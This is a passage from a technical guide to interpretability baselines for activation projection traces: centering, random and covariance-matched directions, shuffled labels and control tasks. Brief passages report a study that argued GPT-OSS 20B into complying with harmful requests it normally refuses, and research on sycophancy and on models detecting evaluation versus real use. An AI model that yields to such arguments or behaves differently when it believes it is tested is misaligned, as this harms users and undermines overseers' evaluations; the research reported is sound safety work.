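Cleaning greatly improved the detection of single emotions but slightly lowered accuracy in all four classification tests. This is probably because a classifier with eight scores can cancel noise that the scores share, for instance by comparing joy with sadness, which isn't possible with a single score. A projection trace is a single score, so the large gain in the first row is more relevant, although it comes from averages over whole texts.

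At the layers the researchers chose, the 50 percent rule removed only one component in each model. That component explained 99.7 percent of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.1 percent in the larger one. The paper does not identify the component, but it may come from a massive activation at the first token, which would shift the average of a short comment more than that of a long one. If so, leaving out the first token might have produced much of the same improvement.

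The removed component seems to have contained little sentiment. At the highest strength, adding the cleaned positive-versus-negative emotion direction to the models' activations moved the sentiment answers 3.5 to 8 times as far as adding the raw direction.

Other users offer less evidence about the effect of cleaning. Vetticaden and colleagues cleaned 23 emotion directions against 250 neutral stories. On new stories, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23, compared with 12 for guessing. They do not report the rank before cleaning, so the result suggests that the cleaned directions work but does not show whether cleaning improved them.

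*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used only 40 neutral stories and does not mention subtracting a contrasting mean, such as the average over all emotions. Principal components usually describe variation around a mean, so removing them may not remove the mean. In a trace, a leftover mean would be a serious problem because all the emotion vectors could still point largely toward the average activation. The study compared emotions with one another, and a shared mean affects such comparisons less.

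### Correcting too much

Corrections can also overlap. In an informal experiment with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, the emotion vectors already had the dataset's mean subtracted. The experimenter then removed a neutral direction as well and used the vectors for steering (adding them to the activations to change the model's behavior). The model produced garbled text, apparently because the shared component had been subtracted twice.

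Subtracting a mean twice gives h_t − 2μ, which replaces the shared component with its opposite. If μ is a global mean, the second subtraction only shifts a raw trace by a constant, but it can change the shape of a cosine trace. Projecting out a component a second time has no effect, because the first projection already removed it.

Removing even one shared component can remove too much if that component is part of the concept. Kuli tested this in Moshi, a speech model. The directions for angry, happy and surprised speech were similar, and adding the angry or surprised direction tended to make the voice sound happy. Kuli therefore removed some or all of the main component that the four emotion directions had in common. The table shows a classifier's score for the intended emotion, as a percentage of its score for real speech with that emotion.

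| Shared component | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 26% | 79% | 145% | 30% |
| Half removed | 40% | 80% | 144% | 10% |
| Fully removed | 2% | 32% | 157% | 7% |

Removing half of the shared component improved steering toward anger, but removing all of it left almost no anger. The cosine between the angry and happy directions went from +0.69 to −0.56, so two similar directions became partly opposed. The shared component may have included the high energy that anger, happiness and surprise have in common. Kuli also scaled each direction back to full length after the removal, which magnified any noise in what was left. Nobody has shown that traces respond the same way as steering, but a trace would lose the same part of the direction.

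Centering by token type can remove real evidence when a stance is expressed through particular words. Suppose that a contrition direction gives ordinary words a projection of 2, that the word "sorry" adds 1 wherever it appears, and that sincere contrition adds 4. A sincere "sorry" then has a projection of 7. If every "sorry" in the reference text is also sincere, the word's average is 7 and centering reduces this projection to zero. If only one in four is sincere and the rest appear in phrases like "a sorry state", the average is 4 and centering leaves 3 of the 4 units added by sincere contrition.

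Centering by position has the same weakness, as with the neutral replies that all end warmly.

One way to avoid losing this evidence is to plot both parts of the trace:

p_t − p̄ = (p̄_w − p̄) + (p_t − p̄_w)

where p̄ is the overall average projection in the reference text and p̄_w the average for token w. The first part shows which words the model chose, and the second how this occurrence differs from the word's usual reading. If only the first part rises, the model is using more contrite words, but each has its usual projection. Whether that counts as contrition depends on why the model chose them. It might have been following a customer-service template.

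Neutral-component removal has a similar problem, because a text can be neutral about one concept and not another. For example, dialogues between a user and an assistant may contain no strong emotion but still vary in deference. If the neutral components are computed from these dialogues, removing them from a sycophancy direction could also remove part of what the direction is supposed to measure.

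### Choosing a method

With so many options, a researcher could keep changing the processing until the trace shows the expected result. The choices have large effects even when the researcher isn't seeking a particular result. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) separates differences between emotion-vector results into effects of the extraction method, its settings and numerical precision. It finds that these effects differ in size and depend on the model, though it measured the precision effect in only two models.

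| Choice | Removes | Leaves | Can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | Nothing | All artifacts | Nothing |
| Global centering | An arbitrary zero point | The whole shape | A constant level shared with the reference text |
| Centering by token type | Each token's usual height | Position, topic, interactions | A stance expressed by word choice |
| Centering by position | The usual height at each position | Token identity, topic | A stance that usually comes at the same place |
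| Cosine | Uniform stretching of the activation | Token identity, position, the shared mean | Information in the norm |
| Centered cosine | Stretching around the mean, and the shared mean | Token identity, position | Information in the distance from the mean |
| Per-coordinate standardization | Dominance of high-variance coordinates | Correlated noise, sink tokens | A concept in high-variance coordinates |
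| Whitening | Dominance of any high-variance direction | Artifacts absent from the reference text | A concept in high-variance directions |
| Z-scoring each trace | Differences in units | The whole shape | The size of movements and the average level |
| Neutral-component removal | The main variation in neutral text | Smaller patterns, many token peaks | A concept that overlaps with that variation |

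The safest rule is to fix the choice of processing on separate data and show the raw trace beside the processed one. Khan and colleagues, for example, fitted their standardization only on training texts and froze it before testing on product reviews. It also helps to repeat neutral-component removal with different neutral texts, as Hollowell did up to 1,000 times in the follow-up study. If a peak appears only in the processed trace, the researcher should find the step that produced it and check whether that step also produces peaks in neutral text.

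## Random directions and other concepts as baselines

Any fixed direction produces a trace with peaks and slopes, because activations differ from token to token. A random-direction baseline measures how large these movements are along directions chosen without reference to the concept. It replaces only the concept direction v and keeps the text, layer and processing the same. If an anger trace climbs by 6 over a reply, and a third of random directions produce at least as large a climb over the same tokens, the climb is not evidence of anger.

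### How far a random direction moves

The simplest baseline uses a random unit vector r, equally likely to point in any direction in the d-dimensional residual stream. Because r and −r are equally likely, the projection h_t · r averages to zero over many draws of r.

To find the spread, turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along h_t. This makes no difference to r, which has no preferred axis, and the projection becomes ‖h_t‖ r_1. The squares of r's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The standard deviation of the projection is therefore

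‖h_t‖ / √d

The typical size of a projection onto a random unit direction is the activation norm divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. With a norm of 64 and 4,096 coordinates, this is 64/64 = 1. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, with a norm of 19,400 and 4,608 coordinates, it is about 286, so a projection of 200 onto an anger direction would be unremarkable.

The spread of projections onto random directions grows with the activation's norm, so very long activation vectors may account for part of the 66.0 percent of random-direction peaks that fell on numerals, punctuation and similar tokens in Hollowell's data. The change in projection between two tokens s and t has a standard deviation of ‖h_t − h_s‖/√d across random directions, and any component the two activations share cancels.

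The factor √d also matters when researchers compare models of different sizes. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how strongly models' activations lie along a direction that represents how common each word is. The values shrank as models grew. Values along any direction should shrink somewhat as the number of dimensions increases, so the study repeated the calculation with 200 random unit vectors. Their values fell much more slowly, with a fitted exponent of −0.79 compared with −2.01 for the word-frequency direction, so dimension alone does not explain the decline. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the word-frequency direction's value was close to the random level.

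### Why this null is often too easy

A uniformly random direction is equally likely to point any way in activation space, but activations vary mostly in a few dimensions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations across tokens, and let d be the number of dimensions. The projection trace along a unit vector r has variance r · Σr. Averaged over uniformly random directions, this variance is tr Σ / d, where tr Σ, the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, is the total variance.

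Now draw directions in proportion to Σ, so that they favor the dimensions in which activations vary most. The average variance of the trace is then approximately tr(Σ²) / tr Σ. Dividing this by the uniform value gives

d · tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = d / d_eff, where d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The *effective dimension*, d_eff, equals d when the variance is spread evenly over all d directions and 1 when a single direction holds all of it (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026, *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*). With d = 4,096 and d_eff = 64, the variance is 64 times as large as in the evenly spread case, and the traces are 8 times as wide.

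These numbers are realistic. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the effective dimension of several models at the last token of the user's request and at a control token that the chat format inserts before the reply. The widening in the table is √(d/d_eff), calculated from those measurements.

| Model | Coordinates | d_eff, end of request | Widening | d_eff, control token | Widening |
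|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | 62.8 | 8 | 14.7 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 42.4 | 9 | 8.6 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 97.3 | 6 | 10.3 | 20 |

Each effective dimension was estimated from 240 texts read at a single position, so none could exceed 239. A trace mixes many kinds of token, so its effective dimension may differ.

Learned directions tend to lie where activations vary most. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that activations vary more across tokens along concept vectors than along random directions. At block 10, the feed-forward layer also shrank random directions more than concept vectors (median gain of −0.34 versus −0.19).

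Sampling error also pushes learned directions toward those in which activations vary most. If the concept had no effect on activations, the difference of means would be pure sampling error, which is largest along the directions in which the example texts vary most. The resulting direction would still usually produce a wider trace than a uniformly random one, and could easily beat this baseline.

### Drawing directions that fit the activations

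A covariance-matched baseline removes this advantage. To construct it, the researcher draws a vector g from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ and divides it by its length. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used this baseline in a study of how models explain themselves, to test whether any direction with typical activation geometry would have had the same effect.

The researcher can generate the random vector without computing the full covariance matrix by taking a few thousand activations from reference text, subtracting their mean, multiplying each by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, and adding them up. The sum has the right covariance apart from a scale factor, which disappears when the vector is scaled to length one.

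An earlier version comes from sensitive-direction experiments, in which researchers push an activation along some direction and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. One baseline pushed the activation toward a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this direction is the random point minus the original activation, so part of the effect came from removing the original activation.

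They proposed the *cov-random mixture* instead, which is the difference between two such random points:

r ∝ x_1 − x_2

Neither point depends on the original activation. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared mean and doubles the covariance, so after scaling to length one, the difference is the same as the covariance-matched draw above.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and their errors had seemed to disturb GPT-2's predictions far more than uniformly random changes of the same size. Compared with a better baseline, the cov-random mixture, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful, although the result varied by layer. Lee and Heimersheim also tried the difference between two real activations, which does not assume a Gaussian distribution, and it had nearly the same effect as the cov-random mixture. Such differences can also serve as baseline directions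 for traces, and each direction requires only two randomly chosen tokens of reference text.

Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS 20B harmful requests that it normally refuses and started its reasoning with increasingly strong arguments that the request was acceptable. The projection onto a refusal direction moved steadily toward compliance, and with the strongest arguments the model complied with 6 of 10 requests. But projections onto about one in five covariance-matched random directions moved as far (p between 0.17 and 0.23), so the movement was not specific to refusal.

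Covariance matching can also fail if Σ includes massive activations, because nearly all the draws then point along the same few coordinates. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets, the effective dimension in Qwen2.5 7B was 1.0 and the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between directions under this null was 0.995, so a thousand draws contained little more information than one. Leaving out sink tokens and standardizing each coordinate raised the effective dimension to 39. But the result can still depend on the correction used. In a test of whether a refusal direction lay within a set of moral directions, the refusal direction scored above the controls after standardizing (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removing the dominant coordinates (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55).

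The null can also be too strict at a particular token. At OLMo 3's control token, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each known moral direction lay in the space spanned by other moral directions. The values were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for covariance-matched random directions. Because these known directions should have passed but didn't, another direction's failure at that token would be uninformative. A positive control, such as a text in which the concept is unmistakably present, is therefore worth running before concluding that a trace contains no signal.

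### From random draws to a p-value

The comparison itself takes five steps:

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the trace, such as the highest value, or the mean of the last 50 tokens minus the mean of the first 50.
2. Draw N random directions.
3. Put each one through everything that v went through when it was read, including centering, neutral-component removal and any search for the best layer or the highest token.
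4. Count the draws whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. Call this number k.
5. Compute p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

The added 1s count the real direction as one of the draws. If v were no different from a random direction, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 directions, and p would be 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time.

The search in step 3 can greatly change how often a random direction matches the result. Suppose a token's projection is 3 standard deviations above the random average. If the researcher chose that token in advance, a random direction would score at least as high on it about 0.1 percent of the time. If the researcher chose it because it was the highest of 200, it should be compared with the highest of the 200 tokens for each random direction. That highest token would reach 3 standard deviations about 24 percent of the time if the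 tokens were independent.

The choice of null can matter as much. In an invented example, an anger trace rises by 6 from the start of a reply to the end. Changes along uniformly random directions have a standard deviation of 1, so none of 999 draws rises as far, and p = 1/1,000. If changes along covariance-matched directions have a standard deviation of 8, a rise of 6 is 0.75 standard deviations. About 226 of 999 draws then rise at least as far, and p is about 0.23.

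The smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), because k cannot be less than zero. With ten draws this is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested against three baselines at once and required p below 0.01. With 100 draws per baseline, the smallest possible p after correction for the three tests was 3/101, or about 0.03, so the paper increased the number of draws to 320.

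P-values at the floor also fail to distinguish strong effects from weak ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), all eight comparisons with 100 random directions have p = 0.010, although the observed effects range from 0.138 to 0.761. Reporting the effect and the range of the random values next to p shows these differences.

A large ratio between the real effect and the random one can be just as uninformative. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed concept directions from activations, which reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by an average of 66.3 percent. The reduction was 2,552 times the median for a random direction. When activations have d coordinates, a random direction shares on average only 1/d of its squared length with any fixed direction. If d is in the thousands, an effective concept direction will therefore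 have an effect thousands of times larger than a random one. As the paper says, this baseline measures dimensionality rather than concept structure.

### Near-chance separation in six models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used random directions to check whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They learned a direction at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then projected the last token of 200 other prompts onto these directions, with half the prompts from an honesty benchmark and half from real conversations. In all six open models, the best layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. Uniformly random directions, redrawn at every layer for each of ten seeds, stayed near chance (0.5).

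Random directions average an AUROC of 0.5 for any two groups, however different, because a direction r and its opposite −r are equally likely, and if r scores 0.8, −r scores 0.2. The spread of the scores is more informative than the average. The paper describes the scores as tightly concentrated around 0.5, which is evidence that the two kinds of prompt are not so far apart that almost any direction would separate them. For a fair comparison with the best layer's score, each random seed should also be scored at its best layer.

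These results don't show how random directions would behave in a trace, because the study read only the last token of each prompt, where the chat format largely fixes both the token and its role. In a trace, the token and its position change at every step, and projections onto random directions vary with both. A direction could fail to separate prompts and still give very different projections for a comma and the next noun. The comparison with random directions also doesn't show that the learned direction responds to testing in particular. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark prompts and the conversations also differ in topic, style and length, though they matched these in the pairs that produced the direction.

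The researchers also used random directions as a baseline for the rank correlation between each prompt's projection and a judge's rating of how openly the model said that it was being tested. The learned direction's highest correlation at any layer in any model was 0.188. In four of the six models, the highest correlation for a random direction, over all layers and ten seeds, was larger than the highest for the learned direction. The learned direction had the higher correlation in Qwen3 32B (0.188 against 0.134) and OLMo 3 7B (0.159 against 0.124). Beating the best of ten random seeds corresponds to p = 0.09. If the learned directions were no better than random ones and the models were independent, the learned direction would still beat all ten seeds in two or more of the six models about 10 percent of the time.

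### Other concepts as a stricter baseline

A random direction has no meaning, so an anger direction might score higher than every random one merely because it responds to emotional text, or to dialogue. Directions for other concepts, learned from similar texts by the same method, share these general tendencies. If joy, fear and surprise rise as much as anger does, the rise is not evidence of anger in particular.

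Here is an invented example for the text "I told you! Twice".

| Token | Anger | Average of other emotions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| told | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| you | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ! | **4.1** | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Twice | 2.6 | 0.7 | **1.9** |

The exclamation mark has the highest anger projection, but it raises the projections for the other emotions almost as much. "Twice" has a lower anger projection, but the gap between that and its projections for the other emotions is much larger.

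*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* used this kind of baseline for its traces. Its 17 directions came from 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, which the researchers grouped by the broad category of the main diagnosis, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. Each direction is the difference between the average sparse-autoencoder features of notes inside and outside a category, converted back into a residual-stream vector. For a patient whose true category is C, the score at each token is

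D_t = h_t · v_C − (1/17) Σ_c h_t · v_c = h_t · (v_C − v̄)

where v̄ is the average of the 17 directions. The true category is part of the mean, so D_t equals 16/17 of the gap between the true category and the average of the other sixteen.

As the right-hand side shows, D_t is still a projection onto one fixed vector for each patient. In a single text, a comma can score high because comma activations point partly along v_C − v̄. Averaging over texts removes this problem, because the study used ten notes from each category and the 17 vectors v_C − v̄ add up to zero. A comma with the same activation in every text would therefore contribute zero to the averaged curve. The curve stayed positive at every position, and the cancellation makes this result much more convincing than 17 separate raw traces would be. The cancellation weakens late in the curve if texts from some categories end sooner than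 others.

Vocabulary can still produce a positive average, because a text about a heart patient contains more words about hearts. In one model, II-Medical-8B, the score was near zero over the opening tokens and later rose on diagnostic terms that fit the category. The study provides some evidence that the signal is not just disease names. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis activated an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best identified each category. This comparison is somewhat unfair because a bare diagnosis has few tokens on which a feature could activate. Full notes from the neighboring category, which are a better test, activated only 0.3 to 0.6 of the ten features.

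The paper used random directions only in its steering experiments, so the traces had no random-direction null. The appendix on the traces describes only the texts and how the researchers chose a layer for each model. A suitable null would draw sets of 17 random directions, compute D_t for the same texts and choose the most responsive layer by the same rule. The average over all layers would be close to zero by symmetry, but the value at the chosen layer would usually be somewhat positive, and the null would measure how large it is.

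The researchers also tested whether D_t, averaged over a whole response, predicts which of two responses clinicians prefer. A surgeon in training and a medical student compared answers to 38 orthopedic cases without knowing how they were produced. They preferred the response with the higher average in 55.7 percent of 194 judgments, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). This rose to 76 percent in the 50 judgments with the largest gaps between the two averages. The researchers had fixed their predictions in advance but had not planned this split by gap size, so the higher figure needs confirmation.

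Related concepts can also provide a p-value for a single text. The researcher ranks the true category's score among all 17, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or 0.059. With 171 emotions the minimum would be 0.006, but this would be misleading because many of the directions are near-duplicates. Subtracting "scared" from "afraid", for example, would remove nearly all the fear. Good comparison concepts are distinct from the one under study but would plausibly occur in similar texts. The researcher should choose them before looking at the trace, and should divide each projection by its standard deviation on neutral text before averaging, so that one trace with a large spread does not dominate the average.

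### The same baselines in steering

The steering experiments in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* show how much a random baseline can change a result. The researchers added a category's direction to the last token's activation and asked the model to choose the right category from the 17. They also added random vectors of the same length and subtracted their average effect. The table gives the change in the probability of the right answer.

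| Model | Category direction | After subtracting random effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.0685 | +0.044 |
| MedGemma-4B | +0.0057 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | +0.0058 | +0.041 |

In MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, random vectors helped slightly more than the correct direction did, so no benefit specific to the category remained. The researchers suspect that the cause is the sparse autoencoder, which came from the parent model. For Qwen, they measured the two values with slightly different settings, so the difference between them is not exactly the random effect.

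For the pretrained Gemma, subtracting the random average makes the effect seven times as large, at +0.041, because random vectors lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.035. Most of the +0.041 therefore comes from that drop rather than from the category direction. Each random average also comes from only three or four seeds, too few for a useful p-value.

Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with two sets of random directions. The vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23. The 95th percentile shift was 2.35 for uniformly random directions and 3.84 for a stricter baseline, random directions within the eight main components of the activations. None of the 320 draws in either set matched the steering vector's shift.

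They also grouped all their comparison directions by their cosine with the real vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 percent of its effect. Uniformly random directions almost never have a cosine that high, since their cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A larger effect than random directions therefore rules out unrelated directions, but a neighboring concept might do nearly as well as the intended one.

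## Shuffled labels and text-only baselines

A shuffled-label baseline shows what the learning step produces when there is nothing to learn, which a random direction cannot show because it skips that step. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "angry" and "calm" among the example texts, learns a direction from the shuffled labels by the same method, and compares its trace with the anger trace on the same generations.

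### Repeating the whole procedure

The baseline takes four steps:

1. Reassign the labels at random, keeping the number of texts in each class.
2. Learn a direction from the new labels, repeating every choice that depended on the real ones, such as the layer, the token, the selected features and the scaling.
3. Project the same generated text onto this direction and compute the same statistic, such as the rise from the first 50 tokens to the last 50.
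4. Repeat many times and compute the p-value as for random directions.

This takes little compute, because the model processes the example texts only once. Each shuffle just groups the stored activations differently before averaging them.

Step 2 matters because a direction learned from few texts in many dimensions can separate those texts even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose the activations vary equally in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and each class has 16 texts. Under random labels, the difference of means is typically √(2 × 64/16), or about 2.8, long. The direction then separates the 32 texts it was learned from with an AUROC of about 0.98, although its AUROC would be near 0.5 on new texts. If the researcher chose the layer by how well it separated the example texts, each shuffled direction needs its layer chosen the same way.

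*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts, then repeated the search with shuffled labels. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels. Across 200 shuffles, each with a new search over all features, it averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The paper used raw differences because dividing by the standard deviation made the statistic larger under random labels than under real ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, describes a similar search over layers. For each shuffle, it subtracts the accuracy of a classifier that uses only nuisance features from the accuracy at each layer, then takes the largest result.

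Shuffling only the test labels keeps the real direction and checks whether its agreement with those labels could be due to chance. The trace doesn't change, so this procedure provides no baseline trace to compare it with.

### Random directions with the right covariance

Under random labels, both class means are averages of n texts from one pool. If Σ is the covariance of the averaged activations across texts, each mean has a covariance of about Σ/n. The covariance of their difference is therefore

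Σ/n + Σ/n = 2Σ/n

A shuffled direction is therefore a random direction matched to the covariance Σ, and the researcher can draw it without estimating Σ. But Σ here describes variation between whole texts, so shuffled directions mostly follow topic and style. For a peak at a single token, directions matched to the covariance across tokens may be the stricter baseline.

In other settings the shuffled baseline is stricter. *What Would Falsify It?* added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The paper then tested whether the models used the cue again when they explained their answers. In the strongest case, intervening on a learned cue direction had a larger effect than intervening on a covariance-matched random direction in all three seeds. But a direction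 learned the same way from scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the cue had named.

### What scaling to length one hides

The covariance also gives the typical length of a shuffled difference of means, √(2 tr Σ / n). Suppose, with invented numbers, that tr Σ is 400 and n is 200, so the shuffled differences have a length of about 2. If the real difference has a length of 10, the labels are clearly related to the activations. But scaling every direction to length one removes this fivefold gap, and the shuffled traces can then move as much as the real one. Using more examples would shorten the shuffled differences but wouldn't change their length after scaling.

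Leaving out the scaling causes the opposite problem. If the real vector is five times as long as the shuffled ones, it multiplies every ordinary fluctuation by five, so its trace would show larger swings than theirs on almost any text. It is better to compare both the raw vector lengths, to test whether the labels matter at all, and the scaled traces, to test whether the movement in this text is unusual.

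Scaling can also turn shuffled directions into near-copies of the real one. Suppose the matched pairs are ideal, so the two texts in every pair differ by exactly the same anger vector. If the researcher swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs, the average difference is a small positive or negative multiple of that vector. Scaling turns it into the real direction or its opposite, so about half the shuffles reproduce the anger trace exactly.

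Luo and colleagues measured this effect with their sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B, which came from 128 matched pairs. Let d_i be the difference within pair i and u the unit vector along the average difference. The standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled and real directions is then approximately

A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels, so adding more does not help. The formula gave 0.606, and the measured standard deviation was 0.577, about forty times as large as for uniformly random directions. About a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector.

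Four of 320 shuffled directions shifted the model's answers more than the real vector did, giving a corrected p of 0.016, above the study's threshold of 0.01. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector. Luo and colleagues point out that the p-value is still valid, but that this similarity limits which alternatives the test can rule out. They recommend publishing the distribution of these cosines beside the p-value.

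### Which units to shuffle

The researcher should shuffle whole texts, because each label belongs to a text. Tokens from one text share a topic and style, so they are not independent examples. Suppose that, along some direction, texts differ with a standard deviation of 1, tokens within a text differ with a standard deviation of 4, and each text has 150 tokens. The variance of a shuffled difference is proportional to 1 + 16/150, or 1.11, when texts are shuffled, and to (1 + 16)/150, or 0.11, when single tokens are shuffled. Shuffling tokens therefore makes chance differences look about three times smaller than they are. Even after scaling to length one, the directions from shuffled tokens would reflect differences between tokens, whereas the sampling error in v comes mostly from differences between texts.

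With matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. If each angry story has a calm version on the same topic, topic cancels out of the direction computed from the true labels. An unrestricted shuffle can put both versions in the same class, so the shuffled directions contain topic differences that the real one lacks.

The same issue arises with brain recordings. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested classifiers on EEG data and, in several analyses, shuffled the diagnoses between whole participants. One classifier distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUROC averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, which gave p = 0.099. Treating each short segment of a recording as an independent example would probably have made the null distribution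 much narrower, and 0.670 could have looked significant.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels are easy to confuse with control tasks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced these to measure how much a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, can simply memorize. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labeled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and remembering its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

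selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network had 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

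*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which would also fit the shuffled-label baseline. But shuffling gives every example its own random label, so nothing carries over to new examples and accuracy falls to chance. In a control task, the labels do carry over, because the words recur with the same labels. A probe that mostly looks up words can therefore be at chance under shuffled labels and still do very well on a control task. The 71.2 percent shows how much a linear probe can achieve by recognizing words.

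Some papers criticize selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives a word such as "love" the same label, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution is then pure memorization, which makes the task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model reached 74.48 percent on a control task. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this needs less tuning of the probe.

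A difference of means has much less capacity to memorize than a neural network, so probe capacity is a smaller worry for most traces. Label controls that account for position are more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore used two controls. The first gave all activations at a position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position, which kept the link between label and position. The real probes scored higher than the second control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

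Restricted shuffling also works for example texts. If angry stories tend to be longer, the researcher can shuffle labels only among stories of similar length. The shuffled directions then also track length, so a direction that tracks only length has no advantage over them. This method requires both labels to occur in each length group.

### A perfect score that could be formatting

An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between the labels and every property of the texts, including length, vocabulary and formatting as well as anger. A direction that tracks any of these properties will easily outperform its shuffled versions. In the earlier invented example, the angry stories had 3 percent exclamation marks and the calm ones had 1 percent. After shuffling, both classes contain about 2 percent. Most shuffled directions then respond much less to exclamation marks, so the peaks on the real trace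 look significant.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built a case where this problem is as severe as it can be. They tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks:

- LogiQA 2.0 has logic problems with four options and stood for deduction.
- ARC-Challenge has science questions with four options and stood for induction.
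- αNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations and stood for abduction.

A linear probe on the last token of each prompt, at layer 32 of 40, identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy on held-out problems (p < 0.0002, 5,000 permutations).

However, each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so "deduction" and "from LogiQA" labeled the same problems. A probe for the benchmark also had 100 percent accuracy. Shuffling the labels could not reveal this confound because it spread LogiQA problems over all three classes, so the shuffled probes could not use format to predict the labels. Shuffling only within each benchmark would not have helped either, because all the labels within a benchmark are the same.

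The researchers then tried several format controls. With only the two four-option benchmarks, the probe was still nearly perfect, so it did not need the number of options. They also report 33.3 percent accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. That figure is hard to interpret, because only αNLI has two options, and a classifier that guessed between the other two benchmarks should still be right about two thirds of the time.

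Their main control used regression to remove the effects of benchmark, number of options and response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format. I think this goes too far, because removing the benchmark also removes the label, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent three kinds of reasoning. They concede in their limitations section that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length to future work. The study does show that a perfect score with a tiny p-value was not evidence that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning separately.

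The steering experiment is inconclusive. Adding the direction between two kinds of reasoning corrected 40.0 percent of previously wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random directions. Five of the 20 did at least as well, so p was 0.286. But the test used at most 15 problems, so it could detect only a large effect.

### How far the words alone go

A text-only baseline tests directly whether surface features could produce the result. The researcher trains a classifier on the same labels and data split, but gives it only the text, not the model's activations. The classifier often uses TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts. These features do not capture word order.

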